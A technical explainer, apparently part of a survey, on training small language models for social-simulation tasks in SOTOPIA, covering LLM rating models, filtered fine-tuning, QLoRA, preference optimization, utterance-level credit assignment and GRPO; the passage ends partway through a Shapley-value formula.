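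Clear criteria help, but they can't make up for a weak judge. In *Audio MultiChallenge* (2025), a test of spoken assistants, six models graded responses against written rubrics and agreed closely with people, with kappas from 0.77 to 0.87. In *Does Capability Transfer to Subjective Behavior — and Would Our Instruments Tell Us?*, Huang, Liu and colleagues (2026) rewrote a rubric for rating emotional support so that judges could count specific things. The spread between strong judges' scores fell by 85%, but Qwen2.5-7B, which is about the size of the small models in social training, hardly improved.

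### Choosing a rating model

The most useful evidence is agreement with people on single conversations from the small model. Agreement on which models are better overall is easier to achieve, because errors cancel out over many conversations. In *Dialogue SWE-Bench* (2026), which tests coding assistants that talk with a user, the judge agreed only moderately with people about the coherence of individual dialogues (kappa 0.51), but it correctly ordered 84.3% of the pairs of systems where people saw a significant difference. That ranking accuracy may be good enough for a leaderboard, but a training filter acts on each conversation's own score, so errors have less chance to cancel.

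Developers should also check agreement on each dimension separately. In *Sentipolis*, agreement between people and models, measured by Krippendorff's alpha (another measure that corrects for chance), was 0.825 with all dimensions pooled but at most 0.732 on any single dimension. Pooling can raise the figure because people and models all score some dimensions higher than others, and this shared pattern counts as agreement.

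A rating model's correlation with people can be low because people disagree with one another. In *Evaluating LLM-Simulated Conversations in Modeling Inconsistent and Uncollaborative Behaviors* (2026), five annotators marked problems such as inconsistency in 36 conversations, and the rank correlations among them were 0.44 to 0.52. OpenAI's o4-mini agreed with them about as well as they agreed with one another. Huang and colleagues put agreement among people on emotional support at about 0.45. When people differ this much, it is fairer to judge a rating model by whether it agrees with them as well as another person would, though a model that meets this standard is still a noisy source of reward.

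A rating model's average bias can depend on which model wrote the conversation. *EmplifAI* (2026), a collection of Japanese medical dialogues, used Gemini 2.5 Flash to rate dialogues by four models. Gemini gave near-perfect marks to those by OpenAI's o3-pro, but crowd workers did not. Its scores didn't correlate with people's for o3-pro, though they did for most of the other models. A small model's ratings could reach the same ceiling as it improves during training. A rating model may also favor its own writing, but *Breakdowns in Conversational AI* (2026) found little sign of this in GPT-4o, whose ratings differed from people's by about as much for its own dialogues as for those of other models.

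Running the same judge again is a poor test of its accuracy, and a second judge from another developer is more informative. Huang and colleagues found that repeated ratings by one judge differed by about 0.1 point on a ten-point scale, while ratings by judges from different model families differed by 1.4 points.

Before paying for human ratings, developers can test a candidate rating model on conversations whose results they already know. *SIT-Eval* (2026), which evaluates AI tutors, calibrates its judge this way on "golden" dialogues. For social tasks, the test conversations could include a sale that closes at the target price, a polite refusal that sounds like a yes, and a character who gives away a secret in passing. If the candidate passes, people still need to check its ratings of the small model's own conversations, and to check again after each round of training, because training on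 the ratings changes the small model.

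## Collecting, filtering and fine-tuning on rated conversations

A rating model that agrees with people on the goal score can decide which conversations a small model learns from. Wang, Yu and colleagues used GPT-4 for this in *SOTOPIA-π*, where one round of training has six steps:

1. GPT-4 writes 100 new social tasks. Each starts from a keyword or short phrase in Social Chemistry, Social IQa or NormBank, three datasets about social norms and everyday social reasoning.
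2. Ten different pairs of characters hold one conversation each on every task, for a total of 1,000 conversations. GPT-4 plays both characters for behavior cloning, and the small model plays both for self-reinforcement.
3. GPT-4 reads each conversation and gives both characters a goal score.
4. A filter keeps the better performances, where a performance is one character's side of one conversation.
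5. A program turns every turn of a kept performance into an input-output pair.
6. The developers fine-tune the small model on these pairs.

To make their best model, Wang and colleagues first trained a small model to imitate GPT-4's conversations. The small model then held conversations with itself, and they filtered these and trained it again on the ones they kept.

### Writing tasks in bulk

Wang and colleagues drew 510 phrases, 170 from each dataset, and GPT-4 turned them into 462 tasks, probably because some phrases were too vague to use. For example, "Travel without food" became a road trip on which two friends have packed no food and are hours from the nearest restaurant. One wants to press on and perhaps forage, while the other wants to turn back or find a town.

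Some tasks don't make sense. GPT-4 turned "Being mad at my friend" into a scenario in which one friend has wrongly accused the other of sharing a secret. The accuser's goal is to apologize, but the accused friend's goal is to understand and leave room for the accused friend's feelings, which looks like a second goal meant for the accuser. A goal score for the accused friend therefore means little, but the filter treats it like any other score.

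To produce tasks cheaply, Wang and colleagues skipped the manual check used for SOTOPIA's own scenarios, and they suggest that more careful selection could improve the results. They made sure that no training task was also a test task, but the training tasks use the same 40 characters as SOTOPIA and draw on some of the same datasets. The test therefore measures how well the small model handles new tasks similar to those it trained on.

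### Filtering within each task

The simplest filter would keep every performance that scores above a fixed threshold. Wang and colleagues tried ReST's rising threshold, but it needed careful tuning, improved results only marginally and worked badly when tasks differed in difficulty.

Suppose one character's ten scores are between 7 and 10 on an easy task, such as planning a party with a willing friend, and between 2 and 5 on a hard one, such as haggling with a stubborn seller. A threshold of 7 would keep all ten performances on the easy task and none on the hard one, so the small model would train only on what it can already do. Lowering the threshold to 4 would add some examples of haggling but still keep every performance on the easy task.

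For self-reinforcement, Wang and colleagues ranked the conversations within each task and kept the top 20%, or two out of ten. Every task then contributes about equally, and the small model learns from its best attempts at haggling even if they were mediocre. They report on their project page that 20% worked best.

The ranking doesn't remove all differences in difficulty. The ten conversations on a task each have a different pair of characters, and some characters are easier to persuade. The small model also plays both sides, so Samuel may rank highly because he argued well or because Mia gave in quickly. Fine-tuning on his half of the conversation makes his replies more likely in either case.

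The filter for behavior cloning is looser. It ranks each character's ten performances separately and always keeps the top two. From the third rank down, each character's threshold is the lower of that character's mean score on the task and the global mean over all tasks. If both characters' scores at a rank are above their thresholds, the filter keeps both performances. Otherwise it drops both.

Suppose the global mean score is 5.2. If Character 1 has a mean of 5.4 on this task, its threshold is the global mean, 5.2. If Character 2 has a mean of 4.8, its threshold is its own mean, 4.8.

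| Rank | Character 1 | Character 2 | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 9 | 8 | Keep (top two) |
| 2 | 8 | 8 | Keep (top two) |
| 3 | 7 | 6 | Keep |
| 4 | 6 | 6 | Keep |
| 5 | 6 | 5 | Keep |
| 6 | 5 | 5 | Drop, because 5 is below 5.2 |
| 7 | 4 | 3 | Drop |
| 8 | 4 | 3 | Drop |
| 9 | 3 | 2 | Drop |
| 10 | 2 | 2 | Drop |

Ranks 1 to 5 pass the filter, leaving ten performances, five for each character. At rank 6, character 2's score of 5 is above its threshold, but the filter drops it to keep the two characters balanced. This result depends on using a separate task mean for each character, which is the natural reading of Wang and colleagues' description. With a joint mean, which would be 5.1, rank 5 would also fail.

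The two scores in a row usually come from different conversations. For example, one character's third-best performance might be in the fourth conversation and the other's in the ninth. The small model can therefore learn from the buyer's side of a conversation without learning from the seller's.

Taking the smaller average helps hard tasks, because a decent attempt only has to beat the average for that task. It also helps easy tasks, because if all the scores on a task are between 7 and 10, the threshold is the global mean of 5.2 and all ten performances pass. The cloning data therefore still lean toward easy tasks, although the top-two rule guarantees that every task appears. The imbalance matters less than it would in self-reinforcement, since GPT-4's ordinary conversations were much better than Mistral-7B's.

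### Making a training pair

If a kept performance has ten turns, it produces ten training pairs. Here is the pair for Samuel's reply to Mia, with the text condensed:

| Part | Content |
|---|---|
| Input: situation | Two friends are discussing a weekend trip. |
| Input: Samuel | His profile, including a secret (he gives to charity), and his goal of persuading Mia to come. Extra information mentions shared expenses and more fun with more people. A hint suggests offering material benefits. |
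| Input: Mia | Her profile, with her secret and her goal both marked "Unknown". |
| Input: conversation so far | Samuel has invited her. Mia has declined because of other commitments and suggested another weekend. |
| Input: instructions | It is turn 3. Choose one of five types of action and answer in the required format. |
| Output | `{'action_type': 'speak', 'argument': 'I totally understand! …'}` |

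Both of Samuel's arguments come straight from the input. He ignores Mia's offer of another weekend, which might have been his best chance of a trip with her. If the conversation went well later and earned a high goal score, fine-tuning would still make this reply more likely.

A model that produces text in the wrong format cannot act in SOTOPIA, so some of what a small model learns from these pairs may be the required format.

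### Fine-tuning with QLoRA

Full fine-tuning changes every parameter and needs memory for each parameter's updates as well as for the model. Dettmers, Pagnoni and colleagues (2023) report in *QLoRA* that a model with 65 billion parameters needs more than 780 gigabytes, or about 12 bytes per parameter. At that rate, a 7-billion-parameter model would need about 84 gigabytes. QLoRA, the method that Wang and colleagues used, reduced the memory needed for the 65-billion-parameter model to less than 48 gigabytes.

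QLoRA stores the original model at low precision and never changes it. Each parameter takes 4 bits instead of 16, so it can have only 16 values before scaling. Trained parameters mostly follow a bell curve around zero, and QLoRA spaces the 16 values to match. Each small block of parameters also has its own scaling factor. During training, the computer converts the parameters back to 16 bits for each calculation.

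The learning happens in small added matrices called *adapters*. If a layer of the original model multiplies its input $X$ by a large matrix $W$, the layer with an adapter computes

$$Y = XW + s\,XL_1L_2$$

where $W$ stays frozen, $s$ is a fixed scaling number and training changes only $L_1$ and $L_2$. These two matrices are narrow. $L_1$ reduces the input to $r$ numbers, and $L_2$ expands those to the size of the output. Wang and colleagues set $r$ to 8. For a matrix with 4,096 rows and 4,096 columns, which is a typical size in Mistral-7B, $W$ has about 16.8 million parameters and the adapter has $2 \times 4{,}096 \times 8 = 65{,}536$, or 0.4% as many.

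Carnegie Mellon's Language Technologies Institute released the *sotopia-pi* adapter as a 6.86-megabyte file. At 2 bytes per parameter, it holds about 3.4 million parameters, or 0.05% of the model's size. This small change was enough to produce large gains in GPT-4's ratings of the model.

A larger adapter might have had more effect. The file's size is consistent with adapters on only two matrices in each layer, then a common default. Dettmers and colleagues could not match full fine-tuning of a 7-billion-parameter model with that default and had to put adapters on every linear layer. But they tested this on general instructions, and nobody seems to have repeated the comparison on social tasks.

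Wang and colleagues trained for up to 20 passes over the data. Based on the training loss, they used the version from pass 20 for cloning and the one from pass 5 for self-reinforcement. Training loss measures how well a model reproduces the kept conversations. It can keep falling while the model only memorizes their wording, so it is a weak guide to which version will do best in new conversations.

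### A crude form of reinforcement learning

Fine-tuning on filtered conversations looks like imitation, but it also counts as reinforcement learning with a very simple reward $R$, which is 1 for a performance that the filter keeps and 0 for one that it drops. The aim of reinforcement learning is to raise the average reward of the model's own performances:

$$\bar R(\theta) = \mathbb{E}_{\tau\sim\pi_\theta}[R(\tau)]$$

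Here $\tau$ is a performance and $\pi_\theta$ is the model in training. Offline, the developers only have performances by an earlier policy $\pi_0$, which is GPT-4 in cloning and the small model before training in self-reinforcement. They can still write the same average in terms of those old performances by weighting each one by how much more or less likely it has become:

$$\bar R(\theta) = \mathbb{E}_{\tau\sim\pi_0}\left[\frac{\pi_\theta(\tau)}{\pi_0(\tau)}\,R(\tau)\right]$$

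This assumes that $\pi_0$ could have produced anything the new model might say. For any positive number $u$, $u \ge 1 + \log u$. Applying this to the ratio gives

$$\bar R(\theta) \ge \mathbb{E}_{\tau\sim\pi_0}\big[R(\tau)\log\pi_\theta(\tau)\big] + C$$

where $C$ doesn't depend on the model in training. The first term on the right is what fine-tuning on the kept performances maximizes. Fine-tuning therefore raises a lower bound on the average reward. The argument comes from Qin and Springenberg (2025), in *Supervised Fine Tuning on Curated Data is Reinforcement Learning*, and *Anchored Supervised Fine-Tuning* (2025) sets out the steps. *Think, Prune, Train, Improve* (2025) makes the same connection by showing that fine-tuning on a model's own correct answers approximates a standard reinforcement learning update.

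The bound is exact when the new model is the same as the old one, and it loosens as the two diverge. If ten utterances contain 500 tokens and training makes each token 1% more likely, the whole performance becomes $1.01^{500}$, or about 145, times as likely. The bound replaces this factor with $1 + \log 145$, or about 6. A small model that has changed a lot can therefore improve on the fine-tuning objective without improving its average reward much. In cloning, the two policies are different models from the start, so it is simpler to think of cloning as imitating a selected expert.

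The reward is crude. In the worked example, character 1's scores of 9 and 6 both became a reward of 1, while a 5 became 0. A long performance counts for more than a short one because it supplies more training pairs. Every pair from a kept performance has the same reward, so an irrelevant remark gets as much weight as the offer that closed the deal. With enough conversations, useful moves should appear more often in the kept performances than in the dropped ones, but this is a slow way to find them.

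*Tapered Off-Policy REINFORCE* (2025) explains why ignoring the dropped conversations keeps training stable. A model rewarded for making old, bad examples less likely can keep lowering the logarithm of their probability without limit, until it no longer produces sensible text. The gain from making good examples more likely is limited, because a probability can't go above 1.

### GPT-4's ratings of the trained models

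Wang and colleagues tested each model in conversations with GPT-3.5-turbo, an older OpenAI model, and GPT-4 rated the results. These are the average goal scores:

| Model | All tasks (180 conversations) | Hard tasks (28) | Hard tasks (140) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mistral-7B before training | 5.07 | 3.25 | 3.84 |
| Self-reinforcement only | 5.83 | 3.96 | 4.12 |
| Behavior cloning only | 7.27 | 4.82 | 5.25 |
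| Cloning, then self-reinforcement | 7.62 | 5.71 | 5.34 |
| Self-reinforcement, then cloning | not given | 3.92 | not given |
| GPT-4 | 7.62 | 5.89 | 5.92 |

On all tasks, Mistral-7B started 2.55 points behind GPT-4. Self-reinforcement alone closed 30% of that gap, cloning alone closed 86%, and the combination closed all of it. The combined model's overall score was slightly higher than GPT-4's (3.44 against 3.31). It could outscore GPT-4 because the filter removed many of GPT-4's weaker performances from the training data.

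The results on the hard tasks are less favorable to the combined model. Its main reported score, 5.71 against GPT-4's 5.89, comes from 28 conversations, two for each of 14 scenarios. Wang and colleagues chose this small sample because people had to rate the same conversations, and those people saw a wider gap between the two models. With ten conversations per scenario, GPT-4's score hardly changed but the combined model's fell to 5.34, widening the gap from 0.18 points to 0.58.

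Chance could easily explain the difference between the samples. If single goal scores have a standard deviation of about 2.5 points, which is a plausible guess, the standard error is 0.47 for the average of 28 conversations and 0.21 for the average of 140. The gain from adding self-reinforcement after cloning is 0.89 points on the 28 conversations but only 0.09 on the 140, which are the more reliable sample. If the 28 are part of the 140, the model trained with both methods averaged about 5.25 on the other 112, compared with 5.36 for cloning alone.

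The second stage also brought little benefit in later experiments with stronger small models. In *SOTOPIA-RL*, Yu, Qi and colleagues (2025) repeated both stages with Qwen2.5-7B, using GPT-4o as the expert and the rating model. Adding self-reinforcement raised the goal score from 6.76 to 6.84 on the hard tasks but lowered it from 7.80 to 7.36 on all tasks, where the relationship score also fell from 3.08 to 2.52. The average conversation shortened from 14.4 turns to 10.8, which was probably not a gain in efficiency, given the lower scores on all tasks.

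In *SDPO*, Ma, Kong and colleagues (2025) tried something similar with a cloned Llama-3.1-8B. They took conversations that had gone badly, had the model try again from the turn where GPT-4o located the mistake, and kept the best of five attempts. Fine-tuning on these improved conversations barely changed the goal score, which went from 7.81 to 7.76 when the model talked to itself and from 7.53 to 7.65 when it talked to GPT-4o. When they instead trained the model to prefer parts of the improved conversations over parts of the failed ones, its score when talking to itself rose to 8.56, so the improved conversations evidently contained something useful that the model didn't learn from fine-tuning on them alone.

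Cloning may help less today than it did in 2024. Before any social training, Llama-3.1-8B scored 7.24 when paired with itself, far above Mistral-7B's 5.07, though the partners and rating models differ. Cloning raised this score to 7.81 but lowered the score with GPT-4o as the partner from 7.70 to 7.53. Ma and colleagues attribute the drop to the cloned model becoming easier to persuade. GPT-4's conversations with itself are often cooperative, so a model that copies them may learn to give way and then score lower against a partner that doesn't.

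### Why cloning should come first

Self-reinforcement followed by cloning scored 3.92 on the 28 hard conversations, 1.79 points below the usual order. A difference that large is unlikely to be due to chance.

The order of cloning and self-reinforcement also affects the quality of the data. In the usual order, the cloned model holds the conversations for self-reinforcement, so the top 20% are the best work of a fairly capable model. In the reverse order, the untrained Mistral-7B holds them. Its best two attempts out of ten may include repetition, stalled arguments and failed deals, but the filter still keeps them because they rank above the other eight.

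This doesn't explain why the reverse order also did worse than cloning alone, which scored 4.82. GPT-4's conversations don't depend on the small model, so cloning should have been able to repair most of the damage. Perhaps training on its own weak conversations left the small model with habits that cloning couldn't remove. GPT-4 rated its believability at 7.98, below the 8.25 it gave Mistral-7B before any training. Chance could also partly explain the result, because a difference of 0.9 points between two averages of 28 isn't large compared with their standard errors.

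A small model needs to be reasonably good at a task before it can learn much from its own attempts. Yu and colleagues start with cloning so that the small model produces coherent conversations, and only then move to reinforcement learning.

### What one offline round cannot do

A filter that keeps the top-rated 20% of conversations can raise the frequency of any behavior at most fivefold. Suppose the small model asks what the other character really needs in 2% of its conversations, and those conversations always rank in the top 20%. The behavior then appears in 10% of the kept conversations, so even a model that copied them perfectly would ask the question only 10% of the time. A second round, with new conversations by the improved model, could raise this to 50%, and a third could raise it to 100%.

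Wang and colleagues ran only one round of self-reinforcement. They designed the filter to work without repeated rounds, and they list as a limitation that their offline method can't improve the model iteratively. After training, the small model makes different mistakes and gets different replies, but its training data still come from the earlier model's conversations. Cloning can teach it new behaviors, but only ones GPT-4 already shows.

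More rounds would also amplify the rating model's errors. If GPT-4 overrates conversations in which one character repeatedly thanks the other, that habit can become five times as common with each round, just as asking a useful question can.

Swamy and colleagues (2026), in *All Roads Lead to Likelihood*, suggest that online training often beats offline fine-tuning because, on some problems, judging an answer is easier than producing one. A reward model can then learn to judge answers from relatively little data, and reinforcement learning only has to search among the policies that score best under this simple reward model. Among social tasks, judging is probably most likely to be easier than producing when the goal has a visible outcome, such as a price.

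Wang and colleagues left online training for later mainly because of the cost of ratings. Their own method needed GPT-4 to rate only 1,000 conversations per round, which a university group could afford.

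## Dividing a conversation's rating among its utterances

Fine-tuning on filtered conversations gives the same reward to every utterance in a conversation, including the bad ones. Suppose a small model plays Nora, who wants to buy a used bicycle listed at $200 and hopes to pay at most $160. The partner model plays Victor, the seller. Nora makes three utterances:

- **The question.** Nora asks why he is selling, and Victor says he is moving next week.
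- **The insult.** She calls $200 a ridiculous price for such an old bike. Victor defends the price but comes down to $190.
- **The offer.** She offers $175 in cash and says she can collect the bike tonight, so that it's gone before he moves. Victor accepts.

The rating model gives Nora a goal score of 6. Her question got her the information she based her offer on, and her insult probably cost her money, but the 6 applies equally to both. If the filter keeps this conversation, training on it makes both good questions and insults more likely.

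The credit assignment problem is working out which actions earned a reward. Work from 2025 and 2026 tries to solve it by replaying the conversation from the point of the mistake, asking a larger model to divide the credit, simulating the conversation without each utterance, or rating progress before and after each one.

### Replaying from the mistake

Ma and colleagues used segment-level direct preference optimization (*SDPO*) to train their cloned Llama-3.1-8B on replays of conversations that had gone badly. They treated the model's conversations with itself and with GPT-4o as possible failures if the goal score was below 7, and used GPT-4o to look for a turn that mattered for the goal and could have gone better. They then replayed the conversation five times from that turn. If the best replay had a higher goal or relationship score than the original, GPT-4o marked the segment of the replay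 that made the difference, and a program cut a segment of the same length from the failed conversation.

In Nora's conversation, GPT-4o would probably pick the insult. In the best replay, she might ask whether it would help to have the bike gone tonight, hear that it would, and get it for $160. Her two utterances there form the preferred segment, and the insult and the original offer form the rejected one. Her earlier question comes before both segments, so this training doesn't affect it directly.

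Training on such pairs uses direct preference optimization (DPO), which needs no separate reward model. Let $y^w_t$ be the small model's utterances in the preferred segment and $y^l_t$ those in the rejected one, with $x^w_t$ and $x^l_t$ as their contexts. The loss is

$$L(\theta) = -\mathbb{E}\left[\log \sigma\left(\sum_{t=e}^{e+k-1}\beta\left(\log\frac{\pi_\theta(y^w_t\mid x^w_t)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y^w_t\mid x^w_t)} - \log\frac{\pi_\theta(y^l_t\mid x^l_t)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y^l_t\mid x^l_t)}\right)\right)\right]$$

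Here $e$ is the turn where the segments begin and $k$ is the number of the model's utterances in each. The function $\sigma$ converts any number to a value between 0 and 1, $\pi_{\text{ref}}$ is a frozen copy of the cloned model, and $\beta$ is a scaling constant, set to 0.1. Each fraction measures how much more or less likely an utterance has become since training began. The loss falls when the preferred segment gains probability relative to the rejected one, so the model learns from bad utterances as well as good ones.

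The segments have equal lengths so that an unknown constant cancels out of the loss. In the derivation, the reward for each utterance contains this constant, $\beta \log Z$, so comparing a segment of $T_w$ utterances with one of $T_l$ leaves $(T_w - T_l)\,\beta\log Z$, which disappears only if the lengths match. Ma and colleagues also tried unequal lengths. When the rejected segment was longer, training collapsed and the model could no longer hold a conversation. When the preferred segment was longer, the model still worked but scored lower than with equal segments.

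These are the goal scores for the cloned model and for three ways of training it further:

| Training after cloning | All tasks, with itself | All tasks, with GPT-4o | Hard tasks, with itself | Hard tasks, with GPT-4o |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 7.81 | 7.53 | 6.51 | 5.71 |
| Preferences between single utterances (DPO) | 7.95 | 7.80 | 6.69 | 6.37 |
| Preferences between whole conversations (ETO) | 8.29 | 8.02 | 6.40 | 6.47 |
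| Preferences between segments (SDPO) | 8.56 | 8.13 | 7.10 | 6.69 |

Segments did best in every column, though their advantage over whole conversations is only 0.11 on all tasks with GPT-4o, and each figure comes from a single test. ETO's preferred conversations, which started from scratch, scored higher than SDPO's replays. SDPO still trained the better model, perhaps because its pairs isolate the mistake. When a conversation starts over, the partner can also behave differently from the first turn, so the higher score may be due to the partner.

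Replays by a stronger model, GPT-4-turbo, were also less useful. They scored higher than the small model's own replays, but training on them gave a goal score of 8.11, compared with 8.42 from training on the small model's replays with the same partner.

The method depends on GPT-4o finding the right turn. Three of the researchers checked 40 pairs and on average judged its choice correct in 27.3, ambiguous in 10.7 and wrong in 2.0. In the ambiguous cases they mostly found the choice reasonable but couldn't tell whether it was the best one. Even when the choice is correct, the rejected segment can contain turns without errors, as Ma and colleagues acknowledge. Nora's cash offer was sensible, but it falls in the rejected segment, so training makes it less likely.

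### Sharing out the credit in hindsight

For *SOTOPIA-RL*, Yu and colleagues had GPT-4o grade every utterance after the conversation was over. GPT-4o reads the whole conversation, including the other character's reactions, and gives each of Nora's utterances from 0 to 3 points for its contribution to her goal. Converting the points to a share $\alpha_t$ between 0 and 1 and multiplying by the goal score $G$ gives the reward:

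$$r_t = G \cdot \alpha_t$$

If the question gets 1 point, the insult 0 and the offer 3, the shares are 1/3, 0 and 1, and the rewards are 2, 0 and 6. The shares don't have to add up to 1, so two important utterances can both get full credit. Shares can't be negative, so a harmful utterance gets 0, the same as small talk.

Yu and colleagues call this *direct* attribution and compared it with three alternatives. *Uniform* attribution gives every utterance the full goal score. *Singular* attribution gives the full score to the most important utterance and nothing to the rest. *Scaled* attribution makes the shares add up to 1. The table shows the rewards each method gave Nora's utterances and the goal score it produced on SOTOPIA-hard, with a cloned model as the partner and GPT-4o as the judge.

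| Attribution | Question | Insult | Offer | Goal score after training |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Uniform | 6 | 6 | 6 | 5.61 |
| Singular | 0 | 0 | 6 | 6.64 |
| Scaled | 1.5 | 0 | 4.5 | 6.74 |
| Direct | 2 | 0 | 6 | 7.21 |

The cloned model scored 6.76 before any of this training, so only direct attribution improved it, and uniform attribution made it much worse. Part of that decline may come from how the uniform reward is defined. An appendix gives it as the goal score divided by the number of utterances, which would favor the kinds of utterances that appear in short conversations. Scaled attribution has a similar bias, because the same total is divided among more utterances in a long conversation.

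### Adding relationship and knowledge

Yu and colleagues repeated the grading for other SOTOPIA dimensions. To put the dimensions on one scale, they took the minimum reward $m_d$ and the maximum reward $M_d$ for each dimension $d$ and rescaled the rewards to run from 0 to 1:

$$\text{normalized reward} = \frac{r_{t,d}-m_d}{M_d-m_d}$$

The final reward for an utterance is the plain average of its normalized rewards for goal, relationship and knowledge.

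The paper doesn't make clear which utterances the minimum and maximum cover. If they cover one conversation, the goal score $G$ cancels out of the fraction, and the best utterance in a failed negotiation gets a 1, the same as the best utterance in a successful one. $G$ affects the result only if they cover many conversations.

Suppose they do, and that goal rewards in the whole collection run from 0 to 10. Nora's normalized rewards might then look like this, with invented values for relationship and knowledge:

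| Utterance | Goal | Relationship | Knowledge | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Question | 0.2 | 0.3 | 0.7 | 0.4 |
| Insult | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Offer | 0.6 | 0.3 | 0 | 0.3 |

The question now gets a higher score than the offer because it brought out the news about the move. Scoring extra dimensions can therefore reward utterances that prepare for later success.

Training on the goal dimension alone gave a goal score of 7.21, and training on relationship alone gave about the same, 7.24. Training on the average of all three dimensions raised the score to 7.81.

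Changing the weights removed most or all of the gain from the extra dimensions, although Yu and colleagues say the choice of weights has little impact. Doubling the weight of goal, knowledge or relationship gave scores of 7.05, 7.41 and 7.27 respectively, which average about the same as training on the goal alone. Adding believability as a fourth dimension lowered the score to 6.30, below the cloned model. Some of the 7.81 score may be due to luck in a single training run.

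### Turning hindsight into a forecast

GPT-4o can't grade utterances this way during training, because it would have to wait for each conversation to end. Yu and colleagues therefore trained a reward model, also based on Qwen2.5-7B, to predict the grades from the conversation up to and including the utterance. It minimizes the squared error

$$L(\psi) = \mathbb{E}\left[\left(R_\psi(x_t,y_t)-r_t\right)^2\right]$$

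where $x_t$ is the context, $y_t$ is the utterance and $r_t$ is the grade GPT-4o gave in hindsight. The prediction that minimizes squared error is the average grade for similar utterances in similar contexts. Nora's question might earn a high grade when Victor mentions his move and a low one when he says only that he no longer rides. The reward model doesn't know how Victor will answer, so it learns a value in between. With enough examples, hindsight about individual conversations becomes a forecast of how an utterance usually turns out.

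Yu and colleagues tested whether hindsight mattered by showing the labeler only the conversation so far. Training on those labels gave a goal score of 6.69, slightly below the cloned model's 6.76, while training on labels made with hindsight gave 7.81. The reward models had the same information in both cases, so the difference came from the labels.

The labels depend less on which model makes them. Models weaker than GPT-4o gave similar labels, with correlations above 0.7. This agreement doesn't prove the labels right, since the models could share a bias. Yu and colleagues also had four people label 20 conversations. GPT-4o's correlations with the individual annotators ranged from 0.64 to 0.77, compared with 0.72 to 0.93 among the annotators. By this measure, GPT-4o is a reasonable labeler, but it agrees with people less than they agree with one another.

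### Training with GRPO

With a reward model in place, online training becomes affordable. Yu and colleagues used group relative policy optimization (GRPO), which comes from *DeepSeekMath* (2024). The model in training writes a group of $K$ replies to the same context, and the reward model scores each one. A reply's *advantage* measures how it compares with the rest of its group:

$$A_i = \frac{r_i - \text{mean}(r_1,\dots,r_K)}{\text{std}(r_1,\dots,r_K)}$$

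Suppose the small model writes four replies for Nora's second turn. The insult gets a reward of 0, two ordinary questions about the price get 0.4 each, and a suggestion to collect the bike before the move gets 0.8. The mean is 0.4 and the standard deviation is 0.28, so the advantages are about -1.4, 0, 0 and 1.4. Training makes the insult less likely and the suggestion more likely, but does not directly raise or lower the probability of the two questions.

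The full objective, as *Implicit Hierarchical GRPO* (2026) writes it, is to maximize

$$J(\theta) = \mathbb{E}\left[\frac{1}{K}\sum_{i=1}^{K}\frac{1}{|y_i|}\sum_{t=1}^{|y_i|}\min\Big(\rho_{i,t}A_i,\ \text{clip}(\rho_{i,t},\,1-\epsilon,\,1+\epsilon)\,A_i\Big)\right]$$

In this formula, $t$ is a token's position in reply $y_i$, and $\rho_{i,t}$ is the token's probability under the current model divided by its probability under the model that wrote the reply. Clipping this ratio removes the incentive to change any token's probability by much in one update. Many versions, including the standard one, also penalize the model for drifting from a frozen copy of itself.

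PPO uses a similar objective, but it needs another model to estimate the expected reward. GRPO uses the group average instead. According to the textbook *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2025), this reduces the number of models in memory from three to two (not counting the reward model), but GRPO usually samples many more replies per prompt (Yu and colleagues used 16).

Dividing by the standard deviation can amplify noise in the rewards. If the four replies had rewards of 0.39, 0.40, 0.40 and 0.41, their advantages would again be -1.4, 0, 0 and 1.4. A difference of 0.02, which may be only an error by the reward model, would have the same effect on training as a difference of 0.8.

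In *SOTOPIA-RL*, all the replies in a group respond to the same turn, and the conversation doesn't continue from any of them. The small model can therefore learn about a reply's later consequences only from the reward model's predictions.

That forecast may not fully explain the improvement. Yu and colleagues also used their reward models without reinforcement learning, by having each one pick the best of several replies from the cloned model. The three-dimension reward model, which gave the best result with GRPO, scored only 6.85 this way, compared with 7.20 for the one trained on scaled attribution. Yu and colleagues suggest that the combined reward keeps training from overfitting to any single dimension, which would fit with its advantage over the other reward models appearing only during reinforcement learning.

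### Beating GPT-4o with GPT-4o as the judge

*SOTOPIA-RL* uses GPT-4o as the partner for its main result. On SOTOPIA-hard, the trained 7-billion-parameter model had a goal score of 7.17, compared with 6.97 for GPT-4o. Yu and colleagues argue that this goes beyond distillation, the transfer of a larger model's abilities to a smaller one, because a model distilled from GPT-4o could at best equal it.

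Even with behavior cloning alone, a small model can outscore the expert it copies, because filtering removes the expert's weaker conversations from the training data. In *Enhancing Social Intelligence in LLMs with Hierarchical Reasoning and Utterance-Level Goal Rewarding*, a small model cloned from GPT-4o's highest-scoring conversations scored 7.11 on the hard tasks, while GPT-4o scored 6.97 with the same partner. The small model wrote a strategy before each reply, which may have helped, but it was trained without reinforcement learning.

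A small model can also learn from GPT-4o's judgment rather than its behavior. For *SOTOPIA-RL*, GPT-4o labeled the utterances with the whole conversation in view, which it doesn't have when it plays a character. The small model was then trained directly for high labels, while GPT-4o played without any such training and also judged the result. The small model's win over GPT-4o therefore shows that it more often produces utterances GPT-4o rates highly. These may include both good social moves and utterances that just suit GPT-4o's preferences as a rater. People also rated the trained model above earlier versions, by a smaller margin, but they didn't compare it with GPT-4o.

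The lead of 0.20 over GPT-4o is also small compared with the differences between experiments. An appendix to *SOTOPIA-RL* gives 7.39 for what appears to be the same model and partner, while a later team that reran the method got 6.68. When GPT-4o talks to itself, it scores 6.97 on the hard tasks in *SOTOPIA-RL* but 6.10 in *SDPO*. In *Towards Communication-Efficient Social Intelligence in Language Agents*, which has its own test set-up, *SOTOPIA-RL* scores only 3.00 on the hard tasks. The comparisons within the *SOTOPIA-RL* experiments, such as 7.81 with hindsight against 6.69 without it, are better evidence that the method works than the lead over GPT-4o. They show that the labels taught the small model something it hadn't learned from cloning, at least according to GPT-4o's ratings.

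### Simulating the conversation without each utterance

A labeler who knows that Victor accepted $175 still doesn't know what he would have accepted without the insult. *SAVOIR* (Feng, Jiang and colleagues, 2026) estimates this by simulation. For any subset $S$ of Nora's utterances, it builds a history with only those utterances and the partner's replies to them. Two models then continue the conversation to its end, twice, and a rating model scores each result on goal, relationship and knowledge, with weights of 0.5, 0.3 and 0.2. The average score is the value $v(S)$.

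They divide the credit with the *Shapley value*, a method from cooperative game theory for sharing a joint gain among players. The players here are the utterances. If $N$ is the set of all $n$ utterances, utterance $i$ receives

$$\phi_i = \sum_{S\subseteq N\setminus\{i\}}\frac{|S|!\,(n-|S|-1)!}{n!}\,\big[v(S\cup\{i\})-v(S)\big]$$

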